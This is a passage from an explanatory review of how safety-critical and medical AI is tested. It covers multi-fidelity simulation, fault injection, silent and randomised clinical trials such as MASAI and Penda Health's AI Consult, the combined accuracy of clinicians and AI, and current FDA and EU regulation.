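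Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, not just to having two simulators, but their comparison only partly supports this. For one driving system, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random, and for the other it found 22% more. If those percentages refer to the same kind of count as the table, random switching would have found roughly 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone, and most of the gain would come from using both simulators.

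The classifier also takes time to prepare. Running the paired situations for one driving system took 7.4 hours. When the researchers spread that time over six searches, the average time per confirmed failure rose from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate's 99 seconds. A developer who planned a single search would save much less.

A fast simulator can save even more time if it includes only what matters for one safety rule. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes this approach for a flaw in a drone's control software. A full simulation took more than 24 seconds to reach the faulty condition, while the reduced version finished in under half a second. A different safety rule would need a new reduced version.

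### False alarms and missed failures

A low-fidelity simulator can raise a false alarm by showing a failure that does not occur in the high-fidelity simulator, or it can miss a failure that does. Both can happen when the low-fidelity simulator leaves out something that affects the outcome. In Beard and Baheri's grid, the adversary might catch its target in the low-fidelity version but get stuck in a puddle in the high-fidelity one. Elsewhere, a puddle might slow the target and cause a collision that the low-fidelity version would not show.

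False alarms waste time, but the tester can remove them by repeating each failed test on the high-fidelity simulator. Missed failures are more dangerous because testers have no obvious reason to repeat a test that the system passed.

In Sorokin's pedestrian and cutting-in tests, the cheap simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so the software could not fail by overlooking one. This may be why searching on the cheap simulator alone found no confirmed failures when another car cut in, despite about 600 tests each time. Searching on the costly simulator found an average of 129.

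The two simulators also agreed poorly on failures. They agreed on 78.5% of situations for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on safe runs. Fewer than one in ten of the failures found in the cheap simulator also occurred in the costly one. The cheap simulator detected only 11% of the costly simulator's failures for one driving system and 25% for the other. The paper's main text describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but the figures in a footnote imply the opposite.

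To check how many failures SimFusion had missed, the researchers took a sample of situations that had passed on the cheap simulator and ran them on the costly one. Of these, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the motorway test. Any developer who uses a cheap simulator should make this check on a random sample. If 5,000 tests pass on the cheap simulator and 10 of a random 100 of them fail on the costly one, about 500 of the 5,000 would probably fail there.

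Making the cheap simulator look more realistic won't necessarily help. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) propose judging a simulated image by whether the model makes the same dangerous errors on it as on a real image of the same scene. Under this standard, blurring a pedestrian 200 metres from a slow-moving car is harmless, because the car doesn't need to detect that person yet. But a perfect-looking image of a pedestrian directly ahead is a poor simulation if the model detects the simulated person and misses the real one. When they adjusted an image generator, the settings that best reproduced the model's dangerous errors were not always those that scored best on other measures of fidelity.

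### Fault injection in digital twins

A search can also miss a failure because the disturbances it tries don't include the cause. Testers can reduce this problem by listing known types of fault and introducing each one. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *EAST* with a two-armed robot in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a physical system. They based their eight types of fault on published safety failures. One swaps the objects in an instruction, another delays the commands to one arm, and a third makes one arm let go of an object before the other is ready to take it.

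For each test, the program checked whether the fault had taken effect, whether the robot had encountered the intended hazard, and whether it had broken a safety rule. It separately recorded whether the robot completed its task. Of 600 attempts with EAST, 515 produced valid tests. The robot broke a safety rule in 182 of these (35%) but still completed its task in 82 of those 182. A benchmark that recorded only task completion would have counted those 82 runs as successes.

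In one such run, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong place, then finished the original task. Medical AI can fail in a similar way, for example if a surgical robot touches a nerve before removing a tumour.

EAST's systematic selection was no better at causing failures than random selection of valid faults, which led to safety violations in 36% of tests and revealed 39 distinct patterns of failure, compared with EAST's 27. But EAST had better coverage. It produced valid results for 63 of the 74 possible combinations of task, control model and fault in every repetition, while random selection produced them for between 53 and 59. Coverage may matter more to a regulator who wants to know what a developer has tested. The study used only one simulator, and Tian and colleagues did not repeat any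 of the failures on a physical robot.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Schlichting's program made the car fail in 74% of runs, but that figure is not a failure rate in use, as with the search for errors on MedQA questions. To estimate that rate, a tester has to sample cases at random from those expected in use, or correct for sampling dangerous ones more often, as in the rare-event study of insulin controllers.

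The tester can also combine low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators here by running n random cases on both and a much larger number, N, on the low-fidelity one. The N cases include the n run on both. Each run counts as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

- Estimated failure rate = mean of the n costly runs + a × (mean of the N cheap runs − mean of the n paired cheap runs)

The part in brackets corrects for the n cases being easier or harder than average by chance. Suppose a detector fails in 20 of 1,000 costly runs (2.0%) and in 30 of the same 1,000 cases on the cheap simulator (3.0%), with 18 cases failing on both. It fails in 3.5% of 100,000 cheap runs. The 1,000 cases were therefore slightly easier than average, so the tester should raise the estimate. With a = 0.6, the best value for these figures, the estimate becomes 2.0% + 0.6 × (3.5% − 3.0%) = 2.3%.

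The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the paired results. If σ is the standard deviation of the costly results and s that of the cheap ones, then:

- Variance of the costly mean = σ²/n
- Variance of the part in brackets = s² × (1/n − 1/N)
- Covariance between the two = −r × σ × s × (1/n − 1/N)
- Variance of the estimate = σ²/n + (a² × s² − 2 × a × r × σ × s) × (1/n − 1/N)

The last line is smallest when a = r × σ/s, which gives:

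- Smallest variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − r² × (1 − n/N)]

With 1,000 costly runs and 100,000 cheap ones, the results are:

| Correlation | Variance compared with costly runs alone | Costly runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 5,050 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1,940 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1,100 |

Whether this is worthwhile also depends on the difference in speed. If a costly run takes 100 times as long as a cheap one, 100,000 cheap runs take as long as 1,000 costly ones, and doing both takes as long as 2,000 costly runs. At a correlation of 0.9, the combination gives the precision of 5,050 costly runs. At 0.3, it gives the precision of only 1,100, so spending all the time on the costly simulator would have been better.

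A cheap simulator can help find failures even if it barely helps estimate how often they occur. The agreement figures that Sorokin and colleagues report imply that the cheap and costly simulators' results had a correlation of about 0.05 for one driving system and −0.14 for the other. Their cheap simulators were also only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the costly ones. The correlations might differ in ordinary traffic, because a search selected some of the situations used to compare the simulators. A tester could also try the cheap simulator's safety margin instead of its pass or fail result, since the margin contains more information and may correlate more strongly with the costly simulator's result.

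If the system fails in none of the high-fidelity runs, the tester can't estimate the correlation between failures. The rule of three still applies, so 1,000 high-fidelity runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate.

This gives an unbiased estimate of the costly simulator's mean as long as the tester chooses *a* in advance. The two means from the cheap simulator have the same expected value, so the part in brackets averages zero over many repetitions. Calculating *a* from the same runs adds a small bias. Neither version corrects for errors in the costly simulator. If the detector fails in 2% of simulated patients and 4% of real ones, more runs will only produce a more precise estimate of 2%.

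### An illustration for a CT nodule detector

The steps below illustrate how a developer could combine these methods to test a lung nodule detector for one model of CT scanner. They are not a published protocol, and the numbers are invented except for the simulation time, which comes from VICTRE.

1. The developer writes down a safety rule, such as "the detector must mark every solid nodule of at least 6 mm at the scanner's approved settings". The rule also needs a limit on false alarms.
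2. A fast program inserts artificial nodules into existing scans, adds noise and thickens the slices. At one second per test, 100,000 tests take about 28 hours. The search looks for the combinations of nodule, dose and slice thickness with the smallest safety margins.
3. A slow simulator follows X-rays through virtual patients, which took about half an hour per patient on a graphics processor in VICTRE. The developer repeats the 300 worst failures on it, along with 200 randomly chosen tests that the detector passed. If 10 of those 200 fail, the developer needs to find out what the fast program leaves out.
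4. Staff scan a phantom, a physical model of a chest with nodules in known positions, on the real scanner. They use the settings that caused most failures and then simulate the same phantom. If the detector misses different nodules in the real and simulated scans, the slow simulator isn't good enough for this purpose.
5. The developer draws 1,000 virtual patients at random to match the expected mix of patients and estimates the failure rate with both simulators. The slow runs take 500 hours. With a correlation of 0.9, reaching the same precision on the slow simulator alone would take about 2,500 hours.
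6. After correcting the detector, the developer repeats the old failures and runs a new search, because the correction may have fixed only the cases already found.

The developer should complete step 4 before relying on step 5, since a precise estimate from a poor simulator could be worse than no estimate. Even then, a phantom doesn't breathe or have other lung diseases, so agreement on the phantom is only limited evidence about patients.

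Different organisations would probably carry out different parts of this work. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes how this makes results hard to combine in US defence, where contractors and government testers work at different levels of realism, have different aims and often can't share their data. A hospital would face the same problem if a manufacturer gave it only a final failure rate. To check that rate against its own scans, the hospital would need to know which patients, scanner settings and types of nodule the manufacturer had simulated, and which tests the detector had failed.

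## Silent trials, randomised trials and monitoring in patients

A simulated failure rate can't show how a model will handle a hospital's own data or what staff will do with the output. A silent trial runs the model on the hospital's live data but hides the output from staff, so it doesn't affect care. A randomised trial randomly assigns which patients or clinicians get the AI. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, using the AI is probably the cause. Monitoring after release can reveal later changes and harms too rare for a trial to detect.

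### A silent trial that found a faulty model

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney when urine doesn't drain properly. In many infants it resolves without treatment, but some need surgery, and finding out which ones can involve catheters and radioactive tracers. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran it silently from August to December 2020 and reported the results in *The silent trial*.

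| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original model on held-out images | 0.90 |
| Original model in the first silent trial | 0.50 |
| The same trial's images, after a change of file format | 0.84 |
| Retrained model in a second silent trial | 0.92 |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, although 387 were not obstructed. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61) and had a higher proportion of obstructed right kidneys. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84.

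That figure is not an independent result, because the researchers had used the same images to find the fault. The second silent trial is better evidence, although by then they had also retrained the model on data from the first. A corruption test could have revealed the problem earlier, but only if someone had thought to vary the file format. The first silent trial revealed it because the model received images as the clinic produced them.

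A silent trial may still affect care if the people running it also treat patients. Mandy Rickard, a clinician who oversaw the kidney model, learned to anticipate its predictions during the silent phase. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the share of children with hydronephrosis she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. The hospital attributes this to her exposure to the model, but data from one clinician, with no comparison group, are weak evidence that the exposure caused the drop.

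*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the patient. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide. That seems reasonable for large hospitals, but Kwong and colleagues note that a silent trial needs AI expertise and enough patients, which many small hospitals lack. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also can't directly show whether a model saves clinicians time.

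### Breast screening in Sweden

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, after screening failed to detect it. A benchmark can't measure how AI affects the number of interval cancers, because that number depends on what radiologists decide and what happens to the women afterwards.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas.

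| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates with and without AI was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that aim. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents a 12% reduction as a finding.

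The evidence for fewer aggressive cancers is also weak. The AI group had 38 interval cancers in the larger size categories and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 48 and 59 in the control group. With groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time for the larger cancers and 11% for the aggressive subtypes. Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive.

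The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, against about 82 and 93 interval cancers. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening round, and others might never have caused illness. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless.

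The result is useful to a screening programme short of radiologists, even without a proven fall in interval cancers, because the AI group's mammograms took less work to read.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, checks clinicians' notes during a visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its medical records system. A green signal means no concern, yellow marks feedback the clinician can choose to read, and red requires the clinician to acknowledge a warning before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training instead of a medical degree.

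*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County.

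Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because a clinician who learns from the tool with one patient may treat the next one differently. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

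Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. In a hypothetical trial with two clinics, AI lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at the clinic with sicker patients and from 0.8% to 0.6% at the other. If 3,000 of the 4,000 AI patients but only 1,000 of the 4,000 control patients attend the first clinic, the AI group has 96 failures and the control group has 64, even though AI helped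 at both clinics. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model more than one would like in a randomised trial.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Penda's existing quality checks may also have left the tool less room to improve care than it would have elsewhere.

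Null results like this are uncommon in the published literature. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials, of which 81% had a positive main result. Researchers and journals may be less keen to publish disappointing trials, so the share among all trials could be lower.

### Whether earlier tests predicted the trial results

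The study by Korom and colleagues predicted AI Consult's effect on clinicians' notes well. In the randomised trial, physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or patient satisfaction. The Korom study's 16% fall in diagnostic errors would have been too optimistic as a forecast of fewer treatment failures. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve ratings of those notes without changing care as much, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

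Tests on written cases resembled the trial even less. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases. Physicians gave the models higher average ratings in 9 of 11 areas, including the risk of harm. The study did not include GPT-4o and tested the models without a clinician, so it can't show whether written cases would have predicted the trial's result.

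Penda's own quality team rated 99 randomly chosen outputs from the first version of AI Consult and found none harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 Kenyan visits from a later period, before the second version. If the true rate had been 7.8% in both reviews, the probability of finding no harmful output among 99 would have been 0.922⁹⁹, or about 0.03%. Differences in the reviewers' standards are a more likely explanation than chance, though Penda may also have changed the tool in between. A hospital that audits its own software should therefore have outsiders rate some of the same cases.

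Nobody appears to have tested the AI used in MASAI on simulated breasts and compared the results with the trial. In the M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH experiments, FDA scientists tested networks they had trained themselves, which generally did worse in dense breasts. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across breast densities. These results don't conflict, because AI could find fewer cancers in dense breasts and still help radiologists there just as much, but they don't validate the simulations either. In one of the few direct checks of a simulation, Bean and colleagues found that simulated users poorly predicted how people did with chatbots.

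### Why a large trial can miss a rare harm

For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many patients:

- n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm with and without AI. Suppose a serious harm affects 1 in 10,000 patients in ordinary care and AI doubles the rate. The formula gives about 235,000 patients per group, more than four times the size of MASAI's groups. In a trial of MASAI's size, researchers would expect about 11 cases with AI and 5 without, and they usually could not tell that difference from chance.

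The Kenyan trial had much less power than that. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so AI might have reduced these events by about two-thirds or nearly doubled them. The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not show care was equally safe with and without it. Power simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

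A harm that occurs only with AI is easier to recognise, but a trial may include no cases of it. If the harm affects 1 in 100,000 patients, there is a 59% chance that a trial with 53,000 patients in its AI group will include no cases. If 10 million people later receive care with the same AI, about 100 of them will be harmed. Trials can also leave out the patients at greatest risk. The Kenyan trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment.

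### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can cover far more patients than a trial, but it usually has no control group. Recalls and adverse-event reports also depend on someone recognising a problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

Part of the difficulty of testing AI in hospitals is practical. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes work at six hospitals, where the main constraint was the supporting software rather than the models' accuracy. The hospitals needed software to send scans to the right model, display the results, collect clinicians' feedback and record which models were running. With this in place, staff could move a heart-imaging model called CathEF from silent testing to clinical display and then to monitored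 use.

Some faults show up before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. The kidney model flagged every image in the first silent trial, although its earlier sensitivity and specificity imply that it should have flagged about 47%. Counting alerts would have exposed the fault within days. A count would not reveal that a model had started flagging the wrong patients if the total stayed the same. To detect that, a hospital has to check a sample of flagged and unflagged cases against the eventual diagnoses. In breast screening, the last interval cancers may not appear for two years, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the model.

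### Judging clinician and AI together

MASAI and the Kenyan trial compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, without testing the AI alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that the combination is what safety tests should measure. The paper is about laboratory hazards, but the reasoning also applies to diagnosis. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI notices 70% and their errors are unrelated, then:

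- Probability that both miss a hazard = 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

On this reasoning, an AI that would fail most safety benchmarks could reduce missed hazards from 20% to 6%. But people and AI often find the same cases hard. If r is the correlation between their misses, then:

- Probability that both miss a hazard = 0.06 + r × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.06 + 0.18r

With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% of hazards are missed by both, and most of the benefit disappears. The more accurate of two models is therefore not always the more useful. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 tumours. Model A misses 10, all among those 20. Model B misses 30, but only 4 of those are tumours the radiologist also misses. If the radiologist acts on every correct warning, 10 tumours go unnoticed with Model A and 4 with Model B.

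The calculation also assumes that people never give up a correct decision because the AI is wrong. A more realistic formula allows for this:

- Accuracy with AI = h × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × u

Here, h is the clinician's accuracy without AI, u is the share of the clinician's errors that the AI leads them to correct, and d is the share of correct decisions that it leads them to abandon. If h is 80%, u is 35% and d is 6%, accuracy with the AI rises only to 82.2%. If d is 10% instead, accuracy falls to 79%, which is worse than without the AI.

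The Kenyan evidence suggests that clinicians' responses matter a great deal. In the randomised trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The treating clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. With the first version of the tool, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, yet more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. A more accurate model would not necessarily solve either problem.

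Penda's experience suggests that false alarms are more than a minor inconvenience, though Radpour treats them as one compared with missed hazards. Penda's tool raised too many alerts during testing, and clinicians could have started to ignore them, including the correct ones. Penda therefore made the criteria for some red alerts less strict.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The next trial of the SickKids model will measure u and d almost directly. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah, one clinician will draft a plan, see the model's prediction and then keep or change the plan. A second clinician, who won't know whether the first changed the plan, will make the final decision.

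A model's own accuracy still matters, especially where nobody checks its output. In MASAI, the risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, so an error in the score could mean that the person most likely to notice a missed cancer never saw the image.

### What regulators require

US law does not require a randomised trial for most medical AI, and few devices have had one. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness.

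The FDA's most detailed advice on test evidence for AI-enabled devices is a 67-page draft from January 2025. It covers the whole life of a product, including its data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). An FDA agenda places the final version on the B-list, the lower of its two priority levels. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to issue that version, so the document was still a draft then. It was probably still a draft in October, when AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

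Even final guidance would not be binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The firm also describes separate guidance from August 2025 on plans in which a manufacturer states in advance what it will change in an AI device after authorisation and how it will assess the result. Such a plan could require the manufacturer to repeat its stress tests after each retraining.

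Rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper to seek views on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide a clinical evaluation and to keep collecting evidence after release, but it does not generally require a randomised trial of software. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including testing against measures set in advance, robustness to errors and human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date should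 apply to medical devices, because it concerns AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Muneer and colleagues propose making approval depend on formal verification or a search for failures, which neither the FDA nor the EU does. The FDA's guidance on simulation explains how to justify a simulator but does not require one. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the tool's developers could have used it across all 16 clinics without a randomised trial.
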